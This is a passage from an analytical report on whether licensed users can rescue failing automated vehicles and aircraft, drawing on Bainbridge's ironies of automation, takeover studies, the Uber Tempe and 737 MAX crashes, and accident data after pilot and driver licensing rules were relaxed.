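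The FAA could hardly object that checking individuals is impractical at this scale, because the proposal already has the government do it for security. Supervisors and coordinators would go through vetting by the Transportation Security Administration, which can include a watchlist search, an immigration check and a fingerprint-based search for criminal records. The proposal would leave it to the employer to find out whether a coordinator knows what to do when a drone stops responding, but a short written test could be added to the same file.

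Coordinators may also need a practical test, depending on how much a well-trained person with a touchscreen can do in the seconds after the automation starts to fail.

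## Whether a trained user can rescue a failing automated system

Requiring a licence of the person on standby makes sense only if licensed people do better than unlicensed ones when the automation fails. British law is based on the assumption that they do. The states that waive the licence expect the car to deal with its own failures, and the FAA's drone proposal relies on a few hours of company training. All three approaches depend on predictions about how people or machines will behave when something goes wrong. Researchers and accident investigators have gathered a good deal of evidence about how people behave in these situations.

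### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known reasons to doubt that a trained user can rescue a failing automated system come from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the rare, difficult cases and loses the routine work that used to be practice for those cases.

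An operator who has run a plant by hand for ten years can bring the process to a new temperature with a few small adjustments. After five more years of watching a computer run it, she may take over during a fault and overshoot, correct and overshoot again, as a beginner would. She may also struggle to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own corrections. Because something is already wrong, she needs more skill than on an ordinary day, yet she knows less about what the plant is doing than when she controlled it herself. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

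Telling an operator to watch more carefully would not help much. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd for a company to ask a person to check a computer it installed because the computer does the job better, a difficulty that people supervising AI agents may recognise.

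Bainbridge thought human fallback could help with some failures, depending on how fast the failure develops and how easily the process can stop. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure does its damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot automate it and the damage would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, a person who practises often on a realistic simulator can gain time. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

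She also worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Level 3 cars may depend on manual experience in the same way. Most of today's buyers have driven for years, but someone who passes the test at 18 and then lets the car do the motorway driving may never build up that experience. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies from three fields, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

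### How quickly drivers take over

Dozens of research groups have tested how quickly drivers can take over from an automated car. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, perhaps playing a game on a tablet, while the car drives itself. An alert sounds, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake. The average is usually a few seconds.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had their hands free and no visual task, and when the alert was a sound or a vibration rather than only a light. They were also faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

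These results are useful to a designer, but they do not prove that a few seconds' warning is enough. Average times were shorter in urgent situations, perhaps partly because people hurried, and a hurried driver may steer badly. In their slides on the research, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that they had measured how long people took, not how well they drove afterwards. They also warned that averages hide individuals who took much longer, and that collisions come from those individuals.

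The spread in takeover times matters because it grew with the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover times follow the lopsided (lognormal) curve often used for reaction times, with a standard deviation three quarters as large as the mean. If the mean is two seconds, about one driver in 330 needs more than ten seconds, the minimum warning under UN Regulation 157. If the mean doubles to four seconds, about one in 23 does, which makes late takeovers more than ten times as common. Simple experiments in basic simulators tend to produce quicker takeovers and fewer crashes, so on real roads takeovers may be slower and crashes more common.

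As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how people with and without a driving licence handle the same takeovers. Volunteers in takeover studies normally hold a licence, so the studies show only how much licensed drivers differ from one another. An unlicensed person would presumably do worse once they had to steer through traffic, but the size of the difference matters for licensing, and it is unknown.

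The meta-analysis found a benefit from a previous takeover, which suggests that practising takeovers helps, at least in the short term. It found no consistent effect of age, so it gives no sign that decades of driving make people faster, although older people's slower reactions could be hiding a benefit from experience.

Even if licensed people handled takeovers much better than unlicensed people, that would not show that they can rescue a failing system, because a takeover also has to be safer than letting the car stop. The hypothetical car in an earlier section issues a transition demand once in a hundred trips, and its licensed user misses one demand in fifty. If one in 1,000 stops in a live lane caused a crash, and one in 500 takeovers did, the licensed user would nearly double the number of crashes compared with a car that always stopped by itself. If the two crash rates were swapped,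 the same user would nearly halve the number. Takeover experiments that record only reaction times cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

### The test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driving seat, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, was well qualified. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she held an unrestricted driving licence and had completed three weeks of company training. The training included dummy pedestrians on a closed track. She had ridden the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

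The operator of Uber's automated car was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds at a stretch. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to act instead. The operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

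Investigators ruled out licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors. They calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash, so a human could probably have prevented it. The failure came from inattention, which a licence does little to prevent. The NTSB added that people notice failures less often when the automation rarely fails, so improving the software can make the person supervising it less dependable.

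Uber could have done more about this than any licensing office. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one. It seldom reviewed the footage from the cameras pointed at its test drivers, even though occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 of them using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. After the crash, it went back to two people and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

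A simpler automated system might also have saved the pedestrian. The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Without help from a driver, the Volvo braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

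The Tempe driver had a harder job than a British user-in-charge, who may look away until the car issues an alert. But someone allowed to look away would have been no use in Tempe, because the car never signalled the driver to take over.

### What sixteen airline pilots remembered

Airline pilots are a better test of what training can achieve, since they train and requalify throughout their careers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different amounts of automation while a researcher asked about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

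| Skill | Pilots who practised it at least sometimes | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand on basic instruments | 2 of 16 | Missed 7 of 48 target speeds on arrival, against 4 of 48 on autopilot |
| Navigating without the flight computer | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 finished without a significant error |
| Recognising faulty instruments | 7 of 16 | 15 of 16 followed a false airspeed reading until the stall warning |

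The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but largely intact. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even though hardly any practised doing so without aids. Their mental skills had declined much more. Some pilots lost track of where they were on the route, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum height.

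Faulty instruments caused the most worrying errors. All 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong with the airspeed, and 15 eventually diagnosed the problem. But half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilots who reported practising strange instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspected that the airlines kept rehearsing the same few familiar faults.

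Sharing the task with the computer was apparently harder for the pilots than doing all of it, a result that ought to interest designers of partly automated cars. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets if they steered by hand while the computer managed the engines and displayed steering guidance. With both aids off, they missed two.

The study tested only sixteen pilots and had no comparison group who flew without automation. The researchers had also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and told the copilot not to volunteer help, so a real crew would probably have done better. But the researchers describe a 1971 experiment that found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations faded.

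Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the false airspeed. That is only a correlation, but it fits Bainbridge's account. Pilots keep practising the mental part of flying only while they follow what the computer is doing. If drivers are like pilots, people who let their cars drive for years will probably still be able to steer, but they may have more trouble working out within a few seconds why they need to take over.

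### Air France 447

The French investigators' report, BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), describes how the crew of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris faced much the same problem as the pilots in the simulator. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on his rest break, and the two copilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

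Both copilots were fully licensed, but neither had trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Neither called for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, and they did not recover from the stall even though the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA also found that the cockpit's error messages did not help the crew identify the blocked probes or point them to the right checklist.

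This emergency does not show that an unlicensed person would have done as well. The pilots' certificates covered a great deal of flying that they could do well, but gave little assurance that they could handle an emergency they had not rehearsed and had not had to face until the automation disconnected.

### How the 737 MAX borrowed safety from its pilots

Licensed pilots can fail as a fallback for automation, as they did on Air France 447. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX on the assumption that pilots could correct a failure of its automation, and 346 people died in two crashes when they did not.

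The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS operated while the pilots were flying by hand, and a high reading from either of two sensors could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

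To get the aircraft approved, Boeing had to rate how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing chose "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and carries less demanding safety requirements for the equipment. Boeing based the rating on FAA guidance that let manufacturers assume pilots would recognise the problem readily, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls and, if the stabiliser kept moving, follow a memorised procedure for switching off its motor. The passage the NTSB quoted gives no response time in seconds.

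Boeing checked its rating with pilots in a simulator, but the simulation only moved the stabiliser. It did not reproduce a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other alarms. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The pilots had to recognise the runaway stabiliser amid these warnings and conflicting readings soon after take-off.

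By a rough calculation, Boeing was relying on crews to handle unwanted MCAS activations almost perfectly. Aircraft engineers commonly allow a "major" failure up to about once in 100,000 flying hours and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. If an unwanted activation happened as often as a "major" failure may, and became catastrophic whenever the crew mishandled it, crews could mishandle no more than one in 10,000 without exceeding the catastrophic limit. The NTSB examined three flights on which crews faced an unwanted activation, and two of those flights crashed.

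On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes without switching off the motor. They had time, but they apparently did not understand what was moving the nose. The FAA then told airlines to give pilots more detail about the fault and the procedure. The Ethiopian Airlines crew, whose aircraft crashed the following March, discussed the cutout switches and seem to have used them. By then the aircraft was badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The flight data suggest that power to the motor was back on about half a minute before the impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

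Part of the MAX's approval therefore depended on the pilots' certificates. If a machine passes certification only because its maker assumes a skilled user, certifying the machine and licensing the user are not separate layers of protection, and a regulator that later relaxed the licence would have to reassess the machine. The same applies to a level 3 car approved on the assumption that its user will respond within ten seconds. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could cause, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

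### Crews that saved the aircraft

The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. Their captain's control column also shook, and the instruments disagreed. After several unwanted movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain turned off the stabiliser motor. He turned it back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

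This is the best evidence that a trained person can rescue a failing automated system, because a different crew lost the same aircraft to the same fault. An untrained person would not have known which switches to use. However, rescuing a flight does not repair the aircraft. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer, but the aircraft flew again the next day with the fault still present.

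Two Qantas crews had done something similar. In October 2008, false sensor data led an Airbus A330's computers to pitch the aircraft down twice off Western Australia. More than 100 people were injured, but the pilots regained control both times and landed about 50 minutes later. They were cruising at 37,000 feet and had height to lose, unlike the 737 crews, who had just taken off. In November 2010, an engine broke apart on an A380 that had left Singapore, damaging many of the aircraft's systems. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, and they spent about 50 minutes working through the alerts before landing safely. Both crews had time to think once the aircraft was under control.

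Accident reports make people look worse at taking over from automation than they are. When a pilot notices a faulty instrument, disconnects the autopilot and lands, there is usually no long investigation or newspaper story. Nobody can calculate a success rate from famous crashes or rescues, but the rescues show that people on standby can help when automation fails.

### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

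Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots awake. The research shows what happens when one of two qualified pilots is unavailable for a while. It does not compare licensed with unlicensed people.

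Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew had one flight on which a passenger fell ill and one with a double hydraulic failure. The captain left the cockpit for a simulated rest, waiting in a briefing room or the coffee bar, while the copilot flew alone. When the copilot called for help, the captain returned after about two minutes but was supposed to stay out of decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

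In eight of the 18 flights, the copilot diverted to another airport without waiting. Four of those crews changed the copilot's choice after the captain was back on duty. One copilot chose an airport that was closed and realised the mistake only while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot during the hydraulic failure and noticed because an alarm went off. Most captains broke the 15-minute rule by starting to help early, which is understandable but would have been risky if they had really been asleep.

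The researchers acknowledged that nine crews are too few for statistics. Still, the second pilot was useful mainly for catching errors. The copilots could carry out the checklists alone, and several pilots said that the A350's automation made this manageable and that it would have been much harder in older aircraft. The copilots had more difficulty deciding where to go with nobody to question their decision.

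*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. Available equipment could not detect a pilot's incapacitation as reliably as a colleague in the next seat, who in one simulation took about 90 seconds on average to notice it. No technology had replaced cross-checking between pilots. Earlier research suggested that a pilot might need up to 35 minutes to recover fully after waking. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Mexico Business News).

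### When human fallback is worth having

A person can help only if there is enough time, and how much they need depends on what they were doing beforehand. In Tempe, two to four seconds might have been enough for someone already watching the road. That time would be almost useless to someone watching a film, who has to look up, understand the scene and then act. A system that lets its user look away must therefore handle such fast failures by itself, and licensing the user can't make up for a system that doesn't.

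Given about ten seconds, many licensed drivers will take over successfully, but some will not, so the car still needs a safe way to stop. The case for a licence is strongest where stopping is dangerous and tests have shown that ordinary users take over well enough to do better than the automatic stop. Those tests should use people who are not expecting the alert and should include every other alarm that the same fault would set off. Boeing's simulation left those alarms out.

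Training becomes much more valuable when the user has several minutes or more to respond, but only if the user can tell what is wrong. The Lion Air crew that crashed had six minutes but kept countering the nose-down trim without stopping its cause. The previous day's crew recognised a runaway stabiliser and knew which switches to use. An alert that shows the most urgent action may help an average user more than another day of general instruction, though someone still has to know how to carry it out.

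Practice should also match the emergency. For a level 3 car, that probably means surprise takeovers in a simulator, repeated every few years and varied enough that drivers cannot memorise them. The British government was therefore right to ask about recurring training for users-in-charge. Such training would have to supplement the ordinary driving test, because an unlicensed person may lack basic car control and knowledge of the road.

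Whether a trained user can rescue a failing system depends only partly on the user. The maker decides how much warning the system gives and what information it provides. An operating organisation, where there is one, can arrange practice and check that users are paying attention. A private car owner has no such organisation, so if the car relies on its owner to take over, the licensing authority may be the only body able to require practice.

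## What happened to accidents when user requirements were relaxed

Nobody appears to have tested licensed and unlicensed people on the same takeovers, but governments have relaxed the rules for users several times, mostly in private flying. If the old rules prevented many accidents, accident rates should have risen afterwards. Researchers found a clear difference in accident rates for pilots with shorter training and almost none for pilots who skipped the federal medical examination. They did not know for certain how much the pilots flew in either case.

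### Fewer accidents but a higher rate

Accident counts are hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, such as hours flown or miles driven. *Personal Flying Accident Rates of Selected Light Sport Aircraft* (Mills, 2016) lists 40 US accidents in experimental light-sport aircraft in 2010 and 30 in 2013. The aircraft also flew about 25% less in 2013, so the accident rate was roughly the same.

| Year | Accidents | Hours flown | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
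|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 40 | 159,474 | 25.1 |
| 2013 | 30 | 119,108 | 25.2 |

The rate therefore rose very slightly. If flying had fallen by half, the same 30 accidents would have produced a rate of 37.6, an increase of 50%.

Flight hours are harder to count than accidents. The FAA gets much of its information about private pilots' flying hours from the forms they fill in at medical examinations, so a reform that ends those examinations also ends that record.

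### BasicMed: flying without the federal medical

An American private pilot used to need at least a third-class medical certificate, which the FAA issues after an examination by a doctor it has approved. Since May 2017, pilots have been able to use BasicMed instead if they have held an FAA medical certificate at some time since July 2006, see any state-licensed doctor, and take an online course. BasicMed did not change the flying test.

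*Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots* (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021) compared 28,904 BasicMed pilots with pilots who held third-class medical certificates, through the end of 2019. The result depended on the denominator used to calculate the accident rate.

| Measure | BasicMed | Third-class medical |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 1,000 pilots | 6.57 | 4.40 |
| Accidents per 1,000 pilot-years | 3.65 | 3.62 |
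| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 7.32 | 7.04 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.58 | 1.38 |

In the first row, BasicMed pilots look about 50% more dangerous, but the comparison doesn't account for how long each pilot was in the study or how much they flew. The third-class rate is also based on 110,400 medical examinations, and some pilots had more than one. Dividing by the 95,305 pilots instead gives 5.1 accidents per 1,000 pilots. Per flight hour, the two groups' accident rates are nearly the same, and the difference is not statistically significant.

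The BasicMed pilots were also about ten years older, with a median age of 67, and far more of them had once needed a special medical waiver. After Mills and Greenhaw adjusted for age, flying hours and several other factors, BasicMed pilots had 9% higher odds of an accident and 5% higher odds of a fatal one. The estimate for fatal accidents is imprecise, and the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from 28% lower to 55% higher.

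Some confounders probably made BasicMed look worse than it was. For example, 28% of BasicMed accidents involved homebuilt aircraft, against 12% of the others. The short study period may have made BasicMed look better, because most of its pilots who crashed had not gone very long without a federal check. Half had passed an FAA examination within the previous 2.9 years, and the ordinary certificate lasts two years for anyone aged 40 or over.

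In 2023 the FAA told Congress that it had found no difference in accident risk under BasicMed, according to AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn't Raised Accident Risk*. Mills and Greenhaw had earlier warned that failing to detect a difference does not prove there isn't one.

BasicMed pilots are probably less healthy than pilots with third-class medical certificates. Norris, Skaggs and Chidester (2022), in *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots*, followed about 29,000 pilots in each group and counted all deaths, not just those in aircraft. After adjustment for age and medical waivers, BasicMed pilots were 53% more likely to die of a medical cause. They were also three times as likely to die of a heart attack or stroke, which could incapacitate a pilot without warning.

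This could be true without much effect on the accident rate, because pilots seldom crash for medical reasons. AOPA, the private pilots' association, counted ten fatal accidents caused by medical incapacitation from 2017 to 2019 in more than 76 million flight hours, or about one per 7.6 million hours. At that rate, Mills and Greenhaw's BasicMed pilots, who flew roughly 2.6 million hours, would have had about a third of one such accident. Tripling the risk would raise that to about one, a difference too small to detect reliably among 41 fatal accidents.

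Another comparison doesn't require estimating hours. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, sorted accidents from the same three years by cause. BasicMed pilots had two medical accidents and 212 human-factors accidents, while third-class pilots had 15 and 2,128. Medical causes made up about 1% of the total in both groups.

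The study's accident rates are less reliable, because flight hours had to be estimated by assuming that BasicMed pilots fly as much as third-class pilots of the same age. That gave 6.9 million BasicMed hours over three years. AOPA, citing the FAA's report to Congress, put BasicMed flying at more than 15 million hours in 2017 alone, according to AVweb. The two figures can't both be right, and an accident rate based on AOPA's figure would be several times lower.

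The federal medical examination has always missed some illnesses too, because it relies partly on pilots to report them. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimated that unreported health problems contributed to 5% of fatal US general aviation accidents in 2015.

The evidence so far suggests that replacing the federal medical with a lighter check did little to reduce safety in small aircraft. It is less informative about larger ones. According to the FAA's *Regulatory Updates to BasicMed* (2024), Congress has since raised BasicMed's weight limit from 6,000 to 12,500 pounds and allowed a seventh person aboard. An incapacitated pilot could therefore kill more people now than when researchers collected these figures.

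### Sport pilots and the "solid safety record"

The sport pilot certificate, introduced in 2004, halved the minimum flight training from 40 hours to 20 and dropped the FAA medical. When the FAA expanded sport pilots' privileges in July 2025, it cited light-sport aircraft's "solid safety record" in *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Improvements to Recreational Aviation Safety* (2025). The FAA later said the changes rested on "20 years of safety data".

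The FAA's own researchers had found a less reassuring record for the pilots. Norris and Skaggs (2023), in *Exploring the Safety of Sport Pilots*, matched 2,585 sport pilots with as many private pilots who had qualified in the same months between 2012 and 2021. By the end of 2022, the sport pilots had had 113 accidents and the private pilots 40. The sport pilots were 11 years older on average. After adjusting for this, Norris and Skaggs estimated the sport pilots' risk at 1.8 times that of the private pilots. A smaller share of the sport pilots' accidents were fatal, but they still had more fatal accidents, 21 compared with 11.

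The lack of a medical certificate does not seem to explain much of this difference. Among the sport pilots, 3.8% of those who had once held a certificate had an accident, compared with 4.5% of those who had never held one. Training is a more plausible explanation, but so is flying time, because nobody knows how many hours the sport or private pilots flew. If the average sport pilot flew 80% more than the average private pilot, the age-adjusted difference would roughly disappear. The aircraft differed too, and the gap was even larger for accidents with aircraft-related causes than for those with human causes.

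Studies of light-sport aircraft can measure accidents per hour flown, but they cannot separate out the pilots who relied on the relaxed medical rule. Mills found 29.8 accidents per 100,000 hours of personal flying in light-sport aircraft, against 12.7 in other private aircraft. The fatal accident rates were 5.2 and 2.6, respectively. At least 40% of the light-sport pilots in those accidents apparently had a current medical certificate, so many of them were not relying on the rule.

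Anderson, Stolzer and Boyd (2018), in *A Comparison of Special Category Light-Sport and Corresponding Type-Certificated Aircraft Safety*, reported a much larger gap, with light-sport aeroplanes having over 15 times the accident rate of comparable conventional ones. That figure is probably far too high. For the conventional rate, they counted accidents only in aeroplanes weighing up to 1,321 pounds, but divided them by the hours of all single-engine piston aeroplanes with one to three seats. Many two-seat trainers weigh more than that, so the calculation included their hours but not their accidents. This gave conventional aeroplanes a rate of 1.3 accidents per 100,000 hours, about a tenth of the rate Mills found for private flying in general.

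Landings accounted for 40% of the light-sport accidents studied, and in nearly half of those the pilot misjudged the flare, which means raising the nose just above the runway. Student pilots were involved in 34% of the landing accidents but only 12% of the others. These are failures of hand-flying skill. More practice might prevent them, and so could software that did the landing.

The FAA's *2024 Continued Operational Safety (COS) Report* (2025), issued a week before the agency's "solid safety record" announcement, lists 31 fatal accidents in factory-built light-sport aircraft from 2013 to 2017 and another 31 from 2018 to 2023. Because flying increased, the fatal accident rate fell from about 3.4 to 2.2 per 100,000 hours. The drop is encouraging but could be partly luck, since there were so few accidents and the yearly rate ranged from 1.5 to 5.3.

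Whether this record is "solid" depends on the comparison. Bertorelli, in *LSA Accident Review*, calculated a fatal accident rate of 1.6 for light-sport aircraft against 0.93 for all general aviation. GAJSC (2026), a joint government and industry safety group, put the general aviation rate at 0.52 for the fiscal year up to late August. But general aviation includes business jets flown by professional crews, so other personal flying is a fairer comparison. The FAA's stated goal is for light-sport aircraft to match it.

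Even a good safety record for the aircraft would not prove that shorter training is safe. Of the 96 fatal accidents in the FAA's report, 44 involved someone flying under sport pilot rules, but 23 of those pilots held a higher certificate. In another 36, the pilot held a higher certificate and a full FAA medical. The type of aircraft also matters. Trikes, which hang beneath a fabric wing and turn when the pilot shifts weight, had 23 of the fatal accidents despite making up about 5% of the fleet.

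### Ultralights

Nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate for ultralights, which ought to be the best test because their pilots need no certificate. Owners don't have to register ultralights, and the FAA's survey of flying hours covers only registered aircraft.

The closest substitute is "fat ultralights", which were too heavy or had too many seats for the exemption and were later registered as experimental light-sport aircraft. The FAA recorded 124 deaths in them between 2004 and 2024. Plane & Pilot's *Light Sport Accidents* reports that they have fewer accidents per aircraft than other light-sport aircraft, but about the same number per hour flown. The per-aircraft rate is probably lower because many of them are seldom flown.

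The accident record of these aircraft after registration is weak evidence about the effect of dropping the pilot certificate, because anyone who flies them then needs one. No accident data show that pilots of exempt ultralights are as safe as certificated pilots.

### The Ercoupe

The Ercoupe, a two-seater introduced in 1939, is an early example of regulators relaxing a user requirement because of an aircraft's design. Its designer, Fred Weick, wanted to prevent stalls and spins, which killed many private pilots. According to AOPA's *Aviation History* (2019), he limited how far the pilot could raise the elevator, so the aircraft could not easily reach the angle at which it would stall. He also linked the rudder to the control wheel, so the pilot did not need pedals. Plane & Pilot's *The Ercoupe* describes the special pilot certificate that US authorities created for the aircraft, which required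 less training.

In 1952, the Ercoupe had 10.4 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, the worst rate of any two-seater, according to *Carnage in the beginning…*, a historical review in the flying magazine Air Facts. The conventional Cessna 120 and 140 had a rate of 3.0.

The figures do not establish that reduced training was to blame, because they cover one year and do not separate pilots with the special certificate from fully qualified ones. The way people used the aircraft may also have mattered. Air Facts suggests that another Cessna had a worse accident record in 1952 than its successor has today because owners used it to travel and flew low under bad weather to get through. Ercoupe owners may have done the same, perhaps with extra confidence because the aircraft would not spin, even though a design that prevents stalls does not stop a pilot from flying into a hill in cloud.

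### Young drivers: skill, age and exposure

Road safety researchers have better data on user requirements, though mostly from places that tightened them. Under graduated licensing, new drivers first practise with a supervisor, then drive alone with limits on night driving or young passengers, and later get a full licence.

A Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) covered 34 studies of graduated driver licensing. In the first year, crashes per head among 16-year-olds fell by a median of about 15%, and injury crashes by about 21%. Part of that fall came from teenagers driving less, or not at all, rather than driving better. That is still a success for a government trying to reduce deaths, but it is not evidence that the programmes teach skill.

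The programmes may also delay some fatal crashes rather than prevent them. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that the strongest US programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. They found no significant change for ages 16 to 19 combined. Some teenagers may have waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions, and others may have reached 18 with less practice.

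Driver education has a weaker record. In DeKalb County, Georgia, researchers in the late 1970s randomly assigned about 16,000 high-school students to a thorough driving course, a basic one or none. The thorough course produced no lasting reduction in crashes. Lund, Williams and Zador (1986) reanalysed the results and found that students assigned to the thorough course were more likely to get licences and had more crashes per student than those assigned to no course. The course may have taught them something, but it also led more of them to drive.

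Shell and colleagues (2015) found a result more favourable to driver education when they followed about 150,000 teenagers in Nebraska. About 11% of those who took driver education crashed in their first year, compared with 13% of those who instead logged hours of supervised practice. But families chose between the two routes, and more cautious families may have preferred the course.

Experience probably matters more than lessons. In Nova Scotia, Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) found that new drivers' crash rate fell by about 41% over their first seven months. Seven months is too short for maturity to explain much of the drop. Age seems to matter too, since people who start driving later tend to begin with a lower crash rate.

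None of these studies measures the value of the road test, because nearly all the drivers had to pass one. In spring 2020, during the pandemic, Georgia gave nearly 20,000 teenagers licences without a road test. It soon ordered them to take the test by the end of September, which left little time for any difference in accidents to appear.

### Schoolchildren with defibrillators

Automated defibrillators are a closer parallel to automated vehicles than young drivers are, because the machine does the part that once needed an expert. It analyzes the heart's rhythm to determine whether a shock would help, and gives the user instructions. A person still has to notice the collapse, attach the pads and, on most models, press the button.

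Gundry and colleagues (1999) timed 15 untrained sixth-graders and 22 emergency medical technicians and paramedics using defibrillators in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, and the professionals took 67. All the children put the pads in acceptable places and kept clear during the shock. Each minute of delay lowers a real patient's chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points, so the extra 23 seconds matter, but much less than waiting several minutes for an ambulance.

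Untrained people have also used defibrillators successfully in real emergencies. Caffrey and colleagues (2002) studied defibrillators on public display at Chicago's airports, where rescuers revived 11 people over two years. In six of those cases, the rescuer had no training or experience with the device, though three of these six rescuers had medical degrees.

In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed one home defibrillator to be sold without a prescription. A trial by Bardy and colleagues (2008) then showed that having a defibrillator at home could do little on its own to prevent deaths. The researchers gave the devices to half of about 7,000 people who had survived a heart attack, and trained their companions to use them. In the group with the device 6.4% died, compared with 6.5% in the group without. The researchers found no record of an inappropriate shock, but the device was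 rarely useful because many arrests happened away from home or with nobody watching.

Once untrained people could buy and use defibrillators, the device's reliability mattered more. In 2015, after about 72,000 reports of malfunctions over roughly a decade, the FDA required manufacturers to get its strictest form of approval, but it did not bring back the prescription requirement for the home model. This made manufacturers more responsible for safety, since they could fix faulty batteries and circuits and user training could not.

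The comparison with vehicles is limited, however, because a person in cardiac arrest will almost certainly die without help, and even a clumsy rescuer can hardly make things worse. A parked car is harmless until someone sends it onto the road, so the machine has to be much safer before it is clearly beneficial to let anyone use it.

### What none of these cases tests

None of these reforms removed a skill test on the grounds that a machine had taken over the whole task. BasicMed pilots still have to pass a flying test and fly the aircraft. Sport pilots and Ercoupe owners had less training but still had to land by hand, and defibrillator users still have to attach the pads.

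The sport pilots' higher accident risk is therefore a reason for caution about shortening training where the user still has work to do. It does not justify requiring a licence from a driverless taxi passenger, who has no task comparable to landing an aircraft. BasicMed's fairly good record cannot justify dropping that passenger's licence requirement either, because BasicMed did not change who could fly or how much skill they needed.

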